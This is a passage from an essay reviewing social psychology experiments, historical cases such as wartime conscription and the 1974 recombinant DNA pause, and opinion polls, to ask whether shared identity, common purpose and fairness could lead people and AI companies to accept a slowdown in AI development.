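We would learn most from seeing what the company did once the others had verifiably stopped. Even then, matching a short wait would prove little. The six students who matched gifts of up to ten tokens gave less as others' gifts rose above ten. Similarly, a company that matches a two-week wait might take advantage of a competitor that waits a year.

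Until the condition is met, outsiders can judge the company's sincerity by what it does to bring the condition about. Letting inspectors in before anyone else does is fairly good evidence, because it is burdensome and makes cheating harder. Calling for a law that is unlikely to pass is weaker evidence. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company helped shape the wording of the employees' petition, but doing so did not commit OpenAI to anything.

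*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. This helped cooperative players persevere when the group fell behind, but it had no effect on genuine free riders. Talks between AI companies might therefore be enough to persuade those that would slow down if they trusted the others, while the rest would need a penalty.

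Pollsters could test the public in a similar way. They could ask people who oppose a pause for their reasons, then tell a random half to suppose that China had already stopped and that inspectors had confirmed it. If the people in that half who had cited China still opposed a pause, China was probably not their real reason.

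## How shared identity and common purpose lead people to make sacrifices

People sometimes give up money for members of their own group whom they have never met. A shared identity or aim might therefore lead some people to accept a constraint on AI that they would refuse if they thought only of themselves, though none of the evidence is about AI. Experiments suggest that shared identity leads people to make small sacrifices, but psychologists have mostly had to study large ones by asking people what they would do. There are historical cases of real sacrifice, but fair treatment and enforcement usually mattered in them too.

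### Identity, liking and duty

Social identification is how much a person sees belonging to a group as part of who they are. A nurse who feels insulted by a newspaper article attacking nurses, even though it doesn't mention her, identifies with nurses. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, describe social identity as the parts of a person's self-image that come from the groups they see themselves as belonging to.

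Their theory grew out of experiments with "minimal" groups. Researchers told people that they belonged to one of two groups, based on a trivial test or even openly at random. Each person then divided money between two others, knowing only the recipients' code numbers and groups. People favoured their own group, although they gained nothing by it. Turner later had people divide money or points between themselves and one anonymous person. They kept relatively less for themselves when that person belonged to their own group, making a small sacrifice for a group that the experimenters had just made up.

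The participants couldn't have acted out of liking, because they didn't know whom they were giving to. Group identity can also outweigh friendship when the two conflict. Tajfel and Turner mention summer-camp experiments in which boys' friendships quickly broke down once the friends were in opposing groups.

Duty is different from shared identity, since someone may think she ought to pay her taxes yet feel no tie to other taxpayers. In *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Swann, Gómez and colleagues asked people to imagine that they could save five people from their country only by dying themselves. Over 90% said that dying was the moral course, but few said they would do it. Those who said they would tended to have an unusually strong tie to their country, which psychologists call identity fusion.

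In identity fusion, a person feels that the self and the group are one. According to the theory, fused people regard the group's interests as their own and pursue them as energetically as they would their personal interests. Unlike people who merely identify with a group, they therefore don't set their individual selves aside when they act as members.

### A football club and a lifeboat

A common purpose is an aim that members of a group know they share and can reach only together. Most Americans and most Chinese people presumably want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but they don't have a common purpose if each country's people believe that the other country's people care only about winning.

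Supporters of a football club share an identity but have no shared task. They feel a defeat as their own, but they can do little to prevent one. Their identity also doesn't determine how much each of them should give up. One supporter may spend a month's pay on travelling to away matches while another watches at home, and neither has let the other down. If the club needs £1 million from its supporters to avoid imminent bankruptcy, they gain a common purpose, and those who could give but don't are leaving the others to save the club.

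A common purpose gives people a reason to want the work done, but not always a reason to do their share of it. Suppose six strangers in a lifeboat, who share a task but not an identity, have to row all night to reach a shipping lane. Each has a selfish reason to row if the boat needs all six, but a selfish reason to rest if five would probably be enough. The students who had to raise €120 together faced the same temptation to rely on others, and many of their groups fell short.

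After a night of rowing, the strangers in the lifeboat might well think of themselves as a crew. If one of them then gave away his water ration, shared identity and common purpose would both help explain it. Most real cases involve both, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. People who fear AI are more like the strangers in the lifeboat than the football crowd, since many of them share an aim but few think of themselves as a group.

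### How identity could lead to sacrifice

Members of a group might make sacrifices because they care about one another's gains, expect one another to cooperate, or feel bound by the group's norms.

#### Caring about others' gains

In the four-player public goods game, giving a token costs the giver 0.6 tokens, after her own return of 0.4, and gives the other three 1.2 between them. Let *w* be the value she puts on a token in another player's hands, compared with one in her own. She should give if

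1.2 × *w* > 0.6, or *w* > 0.5

So she gives if she weighs others' gains more than half as much as her own. If a stronger identity raised her *w* from 0.1 to 0.4, she would care four times as much about the others and still keep every token. If it rose to 0.6, she would give them all. Real people's behavior changes less abruptly, but the calculation shows how an appeal to identity could have no visible effect on one person and a large effect on another.

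If 1,000 people play and the experimenter still multiplies the pool by 1.6, the giver loses almost a whole token and the others gain almost 1.6 between them. The weight she must put on others' gains to be willing to give rises only from 0.5 to about 0.62, but it is difficult to care that much about each of 999 strangers.

Caring about others can also be a reason to reject a constraint. If Ruth, the bookkeeper, counts strangers' gains from a pause, she should count their losses too, including those of patients who would wait longer for a cure. Identifying with strangers gives her a reason to accept the pause only if she thinks the group as a whole would gain more than it lost.

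#### Expecting others to cooperate

A shared identity can also change what people expect of each other. If a conditional cooperator trusts members of her own group more than outsiders, she will give more to a pool they share, even if she cares no more about their welfare. This generosity is fragile because it depends on her belief that the others will give too, which the next round may disprove.

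Even "fused" people, who have very strong ties to their group, seem to respond to what other members feel. In an experiment reported in *Strongly fused individuals feel viscerally responsible to self-sacrifice* (Chinchilla, 2022), fused people who learned that most members felt no gut responsibility for the group became less willing to sacrifice themselves. They may have concluded that the others wouldn't do the same for them, or that the group didn't require the sacrifice.

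#### Feeling bound by norms

Someone who follows a group's norms may not weigh the consequences at all. A union member refuses to cross a picket line because union members don't do that, even if his going to work would make no difference to the strike. He may also fear his coworkers' contempt, but some people keep to such rules even when nobody is watching.

Depending on its norms, a group of engineers might admire colleagues who delay a risky product or those who ship it first. Reicher, Haslam and Platow (2018), in *Shared social identity in leadership*, argue that people act together because they share an identity, and that effective leaders manage that identity. If so, leaders might be able to make caution part of being a good engineer. But strengthening the engineers' shared identity without changing the group's norms could just as easily speed up AI development.

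An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by changing the game. If the return on each token rises from 0.4 to 0.5, giving becomes worthwhile for players who value others' gains at least a third as much as their own, down from half, so players who care about others' gains should give more. Telling players that the others plan to give little should discourage those who count on others to cooperate. Players who follow a norm should respond to neither change, as long as they believe the norm still holds.

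### When a shared identity changes what people take

In 1986, the psychologists Marilynn Brewer and Roderick Kramer tested how identity affects the use of a shared resource. They gave some of their 88 undergraduate participants reason to think of themselves as individuals, and others reason to think of themselves as members of a group. They also varied the size of the group, and described the choice either as how much to give to a common pool or as how much to take from it. The possible outcomes were the same under both descriptions.

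The students kept more for themselves when they were giving something up than when they were taking from the pool. Students in large groups kept more than those in small groups, but only in the giving version. The effect of identity also varied with these conditions, so the experiment doesn't support a simple rule that people who feel part of a group give more. The eight combinations of conditions averaged only 11 students each, which is few for measuring such differences.

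If the result applies to AI, people might resent a pause that takes away a tool they already use more than one that keeps a new tool from being released, even if they would lose the same amount either way. Advocates of a pause might also do better to describe safety as a shared resource that can be used up. But the students were dividing a pool in a laboratory, and nobody has shown that people would behave the same way under a national policy.

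### Would people die for their group?

Some of the evidence on identity comes from questions about dying. Swann et al. (2010), in *Dying and killing*, gave Spaniards versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill several people. Beforehand, each participant chose one of five drawings of two circles, one representing the self and the other Spain. The circles were separate in the first drawing, and the self was entirely inside Spain in the last. The researchers classified anyone who chose the last drawing as "fused" with Spain. On average, about 38% chose it.

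| What the participant could do | Fused with Spain | Not fused |
|---|---|---|
| Die to save five Spaniards | 75% | 24% |
| Die to save five Europeans (or let another Spaniard die for them) | 63% | 24% |
| Die to save five Europeans while five Americans die | 88% | 10% |
| Push aside a Spaniard who is about to die killing terrorists, and die instead | 63% | 4% |

In the third study, participants could also choose to save the Americans and let the Europeans die, but nobody did, fused or not. Ordinary identification with Spain, measured by questionnaire in all four studies, didn't predict the answers in any of them.

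The fourth study shows most clearly how fusion differs from a common purpose. The terrorists and one Spaniard would have died whichever Spaniard jumped, so the group gained nothing when the participant took the other man's place. In later experiments, Swann et al. (2014) found that strongly fused people ignored the number of lives their sacrifice would save, while weakly fused people were more willing to die if it would save more. Unlike the people assumed in the token game calculation, strongly fused people don't seem to weigh others' gains against their own. A movement of such people might make great sacrifices that did nothing to slow AI development, such as resigning from engineering jobs that equally able colleagues would fill the next day.

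Saying that one would die requires no actual sacrifice, and the first study had only 62 participants. *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) combined 90 studies with 36,880 participants. Fusion correlated at 0.50 with extreme attitudes and behaviour on behalf of a group, such as willingness to fight or die for it, while identification correlated at 0.37. Ordinary identification therefore also predicts extreme commitment, though less strongly, so its failure to predict anything in the Spanish trolley studies looks unusual.

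Fusion's advantage over identification may also be smaller than it appears. Varmann and colleagues found a clear advantage in published studies but none in unpublished ones, perhaps because results that didn't favour the new theory were harder to publish. But among studies that measured both, fusion was the stronger predictor, and whether a study was published made no significant difference. Circle drawings like those in the trolley studies also predicted willingness less well than a later questionnaire did. Most of the studies measured fusion and willingness at the same time, which leaves open whether one causes the other.

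Some of the researchers who combined the studies had developed the theory. Two outside critics, Siromahov and Hata, argue in *Rethinking Identity Fusion* that the theory has serious inconsistencies and gaps. The safest conclusion is that people with very strong ties to a group say they would sacrifice more for it. It is less certain that fusion is a separate state rather than an extreme form of identification with the group.

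People can feel fused with more than their own nation. Swann, Buhrmester and colleagues argue in *What Makes a Group Worth Dying for* that fused people see other members as something like family, which would explain how they can feel so strongly about strangers. Varmann and colleagues report that foreign fighters in one study felt more fused with the Kurds, whose cause they had joined, than with their own ethnic groups. In *When the target matters*, Feigin, Gomez and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version of the theory that also covers leaders and values. A few people might therefore feel this way about preventing an AI catastrophe, but a constraint that affects everyone would also need the acceptance of millions of people who don't.

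### What a common purpose did at Robbers Cave

Shared identity can also divide people who need to cooperate. *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* describes how the psychologist Muzafer Sherif tried to turn boys of about 11 and 12 into hostile groups and then reconcile them. He thought that hostile groups would make peace if they had superordinate goals, which are common purposes that both groups find compelling and neither can achieve alone.

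In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif brought two groups of boys to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys didn't know they were in an experiment, and at first neither group knew about the other. Each group spent some days hiking and swimming on its own, and chose a name. The Eagles and the Rattlers then met in a tournament with pocket knives as prizes. They traded insults and raided each other's cabins, and the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag, according to *Journey to Robbers Cave*, Bazar's history based on the archives.

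The researchers first tried bringing the groups together for meals and films, but the boys used these occasions to abuse one another. The researchers then staged a series of problems. The water supply failed, the camp couldn't afford a film unless both groups contributed, and the truck carrying food wouldn't start. The boys worked together each time. The insults resumed at the meal after they had dealt with the water supply, but the hostility faded as they solved more problems together.

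During the conflict, the boys named practically no friends from the other group. Afterwards, 23% of the friends named by one group and 36% of those named by the other were from the opposing group. The share of the harshest ratings, such as calling all of the other group "stinkers", fell from 21% to 1.5% in one group and from 36.5% to 6% in the other. The two groups still existed, and most boys still had most of their friends in their own, so a common purpose had reduced the hostility without replacing the old identities.

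This was only one camp, and Sherif had no comparison camp where rival groups spent the same extra days together without the staged problems. Some of the hostility might have faded anyway after the tournament ended. Sherif had also run two earlier camps. At the first, in 1949, the boys never made peace, though he had not yet tried superordinate goals. He ended the second, in 1953, after the boys discovered that the adults were experimenting on them. Bazar writes that Sherif's later accounts obscured this reason and merged results from the three camps.

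The psychologist Gina Perry tracked down some of the boys about sixty years later and found that nobody had ever told them about the experiment. Her book, *The Lost Boys*, did much to revive the doubts about it. But in *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative* (2018), Perry acknowledges that the men's memories were often hazy and that she added some dialogue. *Them and Us* (2018), a review of her book in the Dublin Review of Books, concludes that the experiment now looks manipulated, but that this doesn't make the theory wrong.

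What happened at the camp may also apply to rival AI companies, which have separate identities and are competing for a prize, as the boys were. But the boys knew they had no water, whereas people disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### Why people consent to war

In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), the political scientist Margaret Levi studied how citizens respond when governments at war ask them for large sacrifices. She argues that many give "contingent consent", which means they accept a costly demand if they trust the government making it and believe that other citizens are doing their fair share. They resemble the conditional cooperators in the laboratory, except that they also judge whether the government is trustworthy.

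Canada introduced conscription in 1917, during the First World War. Most French-speaking Canadians opposed it, and there were riots in Quebec City the following spring. Levi argues that they opposed it because they had less reason to trust the government. Ontario, for example, was restricting the use of French in its schools. Identity could also explain the split, because English-speaking Canadians felt closer to Britain, and many of the early volunteers came from Britain. The two explanations are hard to separate, since people who feel that their government treats them unfairly may also stop identifying with their country.

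The American Civil War gives better evidence about fairness. Under an 1863 law, men drafted by the Union could avoid serving by paying $300 or hiring a substitute. Labourers shared a nation and a cause with rich men but couldn't afford either option. Many people called the war a poor man's fight, and the draft set off deadly riots in New York, though the rioters had other grievances too, including a fear that freed slaves would compete for their jobs. Congress abolished the payment for most men in 1864, and the draft of 1917 allowed neither payments nor substitutes.

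Enforcement makes wartime consent hard to measure, since a conscript may serve only to avoid prison. Australia is a useful exception because no law forced its citizens to serve overseas during the First World War. Voters twice rejected conscription for overseas service, yet more than 400,000 Australians enlisted. Many felt loyal to Australia or the British Empire, but some wanted the pay or an adventure, or gave in to pressure from their neighbours.

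Many of the volunteers seem to have enlisted out of shared identity and common purpose, while fairness mattered more in persuading everyone else to accept conscription. Enforcement probably helped partly by making the burden fairer, because a willing man could expect that his unwilling neighbour would have to go too. A law that slowed AI development could similarly assure companies that their competitors would have to slow down. But the public would find it harder to judge whether such a law was fair than when they could see whose sons had gone to war, because they may never learn which patients went uncured because of the delay.

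### The biologists who stopped

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have combined bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

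The request had no legal force, but researchers seem to have widely respected it. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. Most agreed to resume all but the riskiest experiments, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its funding.

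A shared identity probably helped. The field was small, many of its leading members knew one another, and a scientist who went against the group would have risked his reputation among the people who judged his work. But the same identity included a strong belief in free inquiry and a desire to be first. Both were reasons to carry on, so identity alone can't explain why the scientists chose caution.

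The biologists also had the common purpose of preventing an accident. None of them could do this by stopping alone, because someone else might cause one. Many also wanted to show that scientists could govern themselves, so that politicians would not do it for them. That second aim was partly selfish, but the pause was still real. Similarly, an AI company that slows down to avoid stricter laws might still make people safer.

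The terms were fair in an obvious way, because the signatories were also giving up the work they asked others to stop. Berg had already put off his own experiment with a virus that causes tumours in animals. Though the rules were the same for everyone, a senior scientist with several projects could wait more easily than a student whose thesis depended on a forbidden experiment.

Formal enforcement can't explain much of the restraint in 1974, because the guidelines came later. But researchers depended on public grants and on journals run by their peers, so they had reason to expect trouble if they ignored the letter. No one can say which of these influences was decisive.

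The scientists also gave up little. The full pause lasted about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment, and they knew that a conference would review it. Little money was at stake yet, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. The moratorium is good evidence that experts will accept a short, clearly limited pause in their own field that applies to everyone equally, but much weaker evidence that companies with billions of dollars invested would accept a long one.

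### Who pays for unity, and who is left out

People can share a danger without sharing equally in the sacrifices made to avoid it. Under a long pause in AI development, a well-paid engineer might lose a bonus, a startup owner might lose her business, and a patient might lose the chance of a cure. An appeal to unity, such as "We are all in this together", could make the owner and the patient feel disloyal for objecting.

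People's silence about a constraint on AI development wouldn't show that it was fair. Tajfel and Turner observed that when people accept a ranking of social groups as legitimate, the groups are less hostile to each other, but those at the bottom lose self-esteem. Conflict can revive when they begin to question their position. A constraint that seems to have everyone's consent might therefore lose it suddenly, once people compare what each of them has given up.

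Unity within a group can also harm outsiders. In the minimal group experiments, people often cared more about beating the other group than about how much their own received, and they gave up some of their own group's money to widen the gap. People who think about AI this way might make sacrifices to stay ahead of China but refuse to make them for a safety agreement that would also benefit China.

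Very strong ties can have worse effects. Varmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between fusion and hostility to outsiders. They also describe research in which Republicans who felt fused with Donald Trump were the most willing to persecute minorities and political opponents violently if he called for it. Anger about an unequal burden can also fall on people who had no part in imposing it, as when mobs in the New York draft riots attacked and killed Black residents.

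Campaigners can unite people quickly by naming a common enemy, but this can start a new conflict. At the 1949 camp, the researchers had the two hostile groups join forces against an outside softball team. The boys got on better for a while, but they were now in conflict with the outside team. Sherif left the method out of his 1954 experiment because he thought that uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run.

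Shared identity doesn't have to turn people against outsiders, though. The fused Spaniards who would not die for Americans were no more prejudiced against them than other Spaniards were, and they were willing to die for Europeans, although hardly any felt fused with Europe. A common purpose doesn't need a human enemy either, since the purpose can be to prevent an accident. The unequal burdens are harder to deal with, because the people who bear them need more than better messaging. If a pause took away Ruth's invoicing tool, paying small firms for the extra work might do more to keep her support than telling her that everyone was making sacrifices.

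## When the community is the nation or all of humanity

National loyalty can make people more willing to accept a costly constraint if they think it protects their country, and less willing if they think it weakens their country. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people who felt closer to their country were slightly more likely to say they followed the rules. In debates about AI, opponents of a slowdown appeal to this loyalty when they warn that China would take the lead. People who feel they belong to all of humanity have less reason to care which country is ahead. But researchers have had little success strengthening that feeling, and people around the world tend to cooperate more with compatriots than with foreigners.

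### National loyalty during the pandemic

In spring 2020, governments asked people to stop travelling, keep away from friends and do without bars and restaurants, partly to protect others. Van Bavel, Cichocka and colleagues surveyed 49,968 people in 67 countries for *National identity predicts public health support during a global pandemic* (2022). People who identified more strongly with their nation reported keeping more distance from others, washing their hands more and supporting the rules more.

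The differences were small. On a scale from 0 to 10, two people in the same country whose national identification differed by four points would typically differ by about half a point on each of the three outcomes. Most people reported high compliance however strongly they identified with their country, with averages above 8.

The researchers separated national identification from national narcissism, the belief that one's nation is exceptional but underappreciated. Narcissism had a much weaker link than identification with hygiene and support for the rules, and none with keeping a distance. Van Bavel and colleagues cite earlier evidence that national narcissists care more about their country's image than about their fellow citizens' welfare. If that also holds for AI, an American attached to other Americans might accept a pause that protects them, while one preoccupied with the country's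 standing would mind losing a race.

People may have exaggerated how well they behaved, so the researchers also looked at Google movement data for 42 countries. In countries where people had expressed more national pride and closeness to their nation before the pandemic, they cut their movements more in April and May 2020 (the correlation with movement was −0.40).

Dang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between national identity and public health support needs to be reconsidered*, reanalysed the data and argue that the effect is greatly overestimated. They grouped respondents by self-reported compliance and found a link between compliance and national identity in only five of the eight groups they could analyse, and those links were much weaker. Some weakening was inevitable, because grouping people by compliance hides any role national identity plays in the differences between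 groups.

Their second and better objection is that richer, healthier and better-educated countries might differ in both national feeling and movement. When Dang and colleagues controlled for these differences, the correlation weakened to −0.29 and was no longer statistically significant. With only 42 countries, neither figure is precise. National identity probably goes with slightly more compliance, but nobody has shown that it causes people to comply more. Van Bavel and colleagues acknowledge that the crisis may have strengthened people's attachment to their country.

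Loyalty to a party can also conflict with loyalty to the nation. Van Bavel and colleagues cite a study of 15 million American smartphones, in which people in counties that had voted for Donald Trump over Hillary Clinton distanced 14% less early in the pandemic.

The larger difficulty in applying this to AI is that a slowdown could put the country behind a rival, which staying at home did not. Apart from the damage to the economy, a patriot had little reason to object to staying at home on the country's behalf. A slowdown in AI could make her feel that she was being asked to choose between protecting her compatriots from AI and protecting them from a rival country.

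### The fear of losing to China

The patriotic argument against a slowdown is that China would carry on and might build the most powerful AI first, then use it against the United States. The dangerous systems would exist anyway, so Americans would have given up their lead without becoming safer. The strength of this argument depends on the length of the slowdown and the size of the lead. A six-week wait would leave most of the lead that Amodei estimates, but a two-year pause would use up all of it. The argument also depends on whoever builds the system being able to control it, because there is little advantage in being first if nobody can.

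In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules on AI even if this potentially meant ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. Swartz notes that President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz have both argued that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead.

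These voters probably do care about the AI race with China. In a survey by the same firm a year earlier, majorities wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development. But "potentially" ceding the lead is a vague sacrifice, like the "slower innovation" in other polls, and some voters may have chosen strict rules because they doubted the country would fall behind.

Voters can also support caution and still want American dominance. In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 50% of respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. Under the first option, Americans would accept restrictions, but their government would also enforce them on everyone else, so a treaty between equals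 might be less popular.

A poll by America's New Majority Project, which publishes its results with advice on how to use them, comes closest to measuring the effect of mentioning China. The project asked people about AI development, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again.

| Preferred policy | Before considering China | After considering China |
|---|---|---|
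| Limit rapid AI development in the US | 66% | 50% |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Neither answer | 15% | 17% |

Support for limits fell by about a quarter, and support for the fastest development rose by 14 points. Some of the shift may have come from the method, because people who hear a warning and then get the same question again can guess that the pollster expects a different answer. A split sample would have avoided this. The project's summary gives no date or sample size. Still, even after a warning designed to make limits look dangerous, more people supported limits than speed, which fits the results from Change Research and Fox News.

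Researchers were testing such arguments before most people had used a chatbot. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes an experiment in which Americans read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- a patriotic article that urged the country to invest heavily and stay ahead
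- a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk
- the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

Only the second article made a clear difference. Among its readers, agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27%. The appeal to a common humanity did little, even though it came with the same warning of war. The articles quoted different people, so Musk may simply have been more persuasive than Hawking on this subject. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that talking about humanity makes people more willing to cooperate with a rival.

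On average, the respondents weakly agreed both that the country should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so many of them apparently didn't see a conflict. Change Research's voters, who wanted both a lead and strict rules, may not have seen one either.

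### Identification with all humanity

*Beyond WEIRD societies* (Hamer, Penczek and colleagues, 2026) describes people who identify with all humanity as feeling close to people everywhere, caring for them and seeing them as members of their own group. Psychologists usually measure this with nine questions answered on a five-point scale. One asks people how much they identify with their community, their country and "all humans everywhere", so researchers can compare the three. Some studies split the answers into a bond with humanity (feeling like part of it) and concern for humanity (wanting to help when people suffer).

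The measure doesn't require anyone to rank humanity above the nation. Someone can give both the highest score, and many people come close.

Hamer and colleagues analysed answers from 9,807 people in 45 countries and found that identification with people everywhere differed fairly little between countries. It was strongest in India, South Africa and Ghana, and tended to be stronger in countries with a lower quality of life. Most of the companies that would have to slow down are in the United States and China, so the people who identify most strongly with people everywhere often have little say over AI development. They would also give up less national advantage, since their countries are not leading in AI.

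### A game with a world pool

People can score high on a questionnaire without giving anything up. In *Globalization and human cooperation*, Buchan, Grimalda and colleagues (2009) tested whether people would give up money for strangers in other countries. They recruited adults from the general population in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Each player divided ten tokens, worth the local equivalent of $0.50 each, among a personal account, a local pool and a world pool. Four people from the same area shared the local pool, and those four shared the world pool with eight others from elsewhere. The table shows what one token was worth to each person, using payoffs that Bownds (2009) reproduces from the paper.

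| Where the token goes | Giver | Each of 3 local players | Each of 8 distant players | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Local pool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| World pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 |

A selfish player would keep every token. Now consider a player who cares equally about the other 11 people, and let *w* again be the value she puts on a token in someone else's hands, compared with one in her own. To her, a token is worth

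- 1 if she keeps it
- 0.5 + 1.5 × *w* in the local pool
- 0.25 + 2.75 × *w* in the world pool

Putting a token in the world pool becomes better than keeping it when *w* passes about 0.27. The local pool becomes better than keeping the token only when *w* passes 0.33, and at that point the world pool is better than the local one. A player who cared equally about every other player would therefore never use the local pool. People who did use it may have cared more about their neighbours than about foreigners, or expected more from their neighbours in return.

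Players in more globalised countries gave more to the world pool, as did individuals with more international contacts and habits. Contributions to the local pool did not fall significantly as globalisation rose, according to National Geographic's *Globalisation increases cooperation at an international scale*. A later paper on the same experiments, *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation*, concludes that identity explains part of the effect. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) adds that people who identified with the whole world supported local and national goals no less strongly than global ones.

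So people don't seem to have a fixed amount of loyalty to divide between their country and the world. An American could accept a slowdown for humanity's sake without caring less about America. But many people fear that a slowdown would make a rival country stronger than their own, which giving a token to the world pool couldn't do.

It is less clear that globalisation produces the wider loyalty. Hamer and colleagues found stronger identification with humanity in less globalised countries, the opposite of what the game suggests. People in globalised countries may be more willing to give to foreigners without feeling closer to them, or the six countries in the game, which are too few to settle the question, may have been unusual.

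Other games show how easily loyalty to a smaller group limits cooperation with everyone else. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports an experiment in which 18,411 people played a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. People cooperated more with partners from their own nation, and this favoritism was similar across nations. It was also similar whether their decisions were public or private, so they were probably not just trying to look patriotic.

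In *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, an online experiment that recruited 1,401 people, players cooperated less globally when they could also cooperate locally. Raising the reward for global cooperation restored it. A voter who worries about AI faces a similar choice, since campaigning for job protection in her own state leaves her less time to campaign for an international agreement.

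### Human identity and helping in the pandemic

Barragan, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,537 people from 87 countries and territories in spring 2020 for *Identifying with all humanity predicts cooperative health behaviors and helpful responding during COVID-19*. They asked respondents about hygiene and distancing, and described four situations in which the respondent could help someone. In one, a family of three had ten face masks and a local hospital urgently needed some. In another, a driver on a lonely road came across a stranger with symptoms of Covid-19.

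Of the ten characteristics the researchers measured, only identification with all humanity predicted all five outcomes. It was also a much better predictor than identification with the nation. Their estimates imply that someone with a fairly high score (one standard deviation above average) would donate about 5.5 masks, compared with an average of five, and would have about a 79% chance of helping the stranger in the driver scenario, compared with 73% for the average respondent.

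Respondents only said whether they would hand over a mask, though, and people who like to appear generous may have given themselves high scores on both the identity questions and the dilemmas. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents had university degrees. Unsurprisingly, people who said they cared about humanity also tended to say they would help a stranger.

*Does Activating the Human Identity Improve Health-Related Behaviors During COVID-19?* (Sparkman, Kleive and Ngu, 2022) tested whether identification causes helpful behaviour. The researchers had some people look at a picture of the Earth from space and write about what they had in common with humans around the world. Others looked at a drawing made of shapes and wrote about triangles and rectangles. The first experiment used 297 students in Wisconsin, and the second used 378 Americans recruited online.

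The exercise did very little. In the second experiment, it raised people's bond with humanity from 3.15 to 3.35 out of 5, but it had no clear effect on their concern for others or on their intentions to wear a mask, keep their distance or get a booster vaccine. Participants could also stay on and search lists of numbers to earn up to $4 for a charity that drove people to vaccination sites. Those who had written about humanity earned an average of $0.99 and the others $0.90, a difference that chance could easily explain.

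This failure doesn't show that human identity has no effect on behaviour. In the second experiment, the correlation between people's bond with humanity and their health intentions was 0.17. Even if the bond caused all of that, the exercise had strengthened it by only 0.24 standard deviations, so the expected change in intentions was

0.24 × 0.17 ≈ 0.04 standard deviations

The experiment could reliably detect only an effect about seven times as large. The result does show that a few minutes of reflection won't make people noticeably more willing to help. Sparkman and colleagues also mention 11 earlier experiments in which researchers tried methods from persuasion to educational activities and had trouble increasing people's identification with humanity.

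Identification with humanity correlated at 0.23 with people's stated health intentions, but at only 0.08 with how much they raised in the charity task. Supporters of an AI slowdown who feel strongly about humanity's future may likewise tell a pollster so, but do little more than other people when helping takes time.

### Does AI make humans feel like one group?

If groups unite when they face outsiders, people might identify more with one another as AI becomes more like a rival species. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) suggested that a growing robot workforce could make people less prejudiced against one another. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, summarise the earlier research as showing that the threat of automation makes people more aware of their shared humanity and less biased against other human groups.

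Wang and Peng asked whether experience with AI has a similar effect even without a threat. In their surveys of Chinese adults in 2020 and 2021, people with more hands-on experience of AI identified somewhat more with humanity, with a correlation of 0.30 in the first sample of 806 people. Using simple AI products often wasn't linked to this identification, perhaps because people who only use such a product don't think of it as anything like a person. In a later sample of 981, people who thought AI would replace almost all jobs also identified more with humanity.

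Wang and Peng's measure makes these results hard to interpret. In the Chinese surveys, they subtracted each person's identification with Chinese people from that person's identification with humanity, so someone could score higher by caring less about China. The reverse happened in the pandemic, when scores fell because identification with China rose while identification with humanity stayed about the same. In a comparison of 90 Chinese and 87 American participants, they used the humanity score alone. It correlated with AI experience at 0.36 for the Chinese and 0.71 for the Americans. A correlation of 0.71 between two such different things is suspicious, and may partly reflect people who chose high numbers throughout.

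More importantly, neither line of research asked whether people would accept slower AI development. Greater unity among humans could lead them to want it, but someone who loves humanity could also want AI as soon as possible because it might cure diseases. In Wang and Peng's first sample, 30% of people had studied AI or a related subject. They had more experience of AI than the others, so they contributed to the link with human identity, but many probably also expected to make a living from AI. Less prejudiced people might be readier to trust an agreement with foreigners, but they would still have to want one.

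People may not see AI as a separate group. When Americans worry about Chinese AI, they think of the Chinese as the outsiders, and a more powerful AI could make that division worse. Even if people came to see AI as an enemy, Sherif's 1949 camp study shows that uniting against an outsider can create a new conflict.

### Whom Americans would trust to oversee AI

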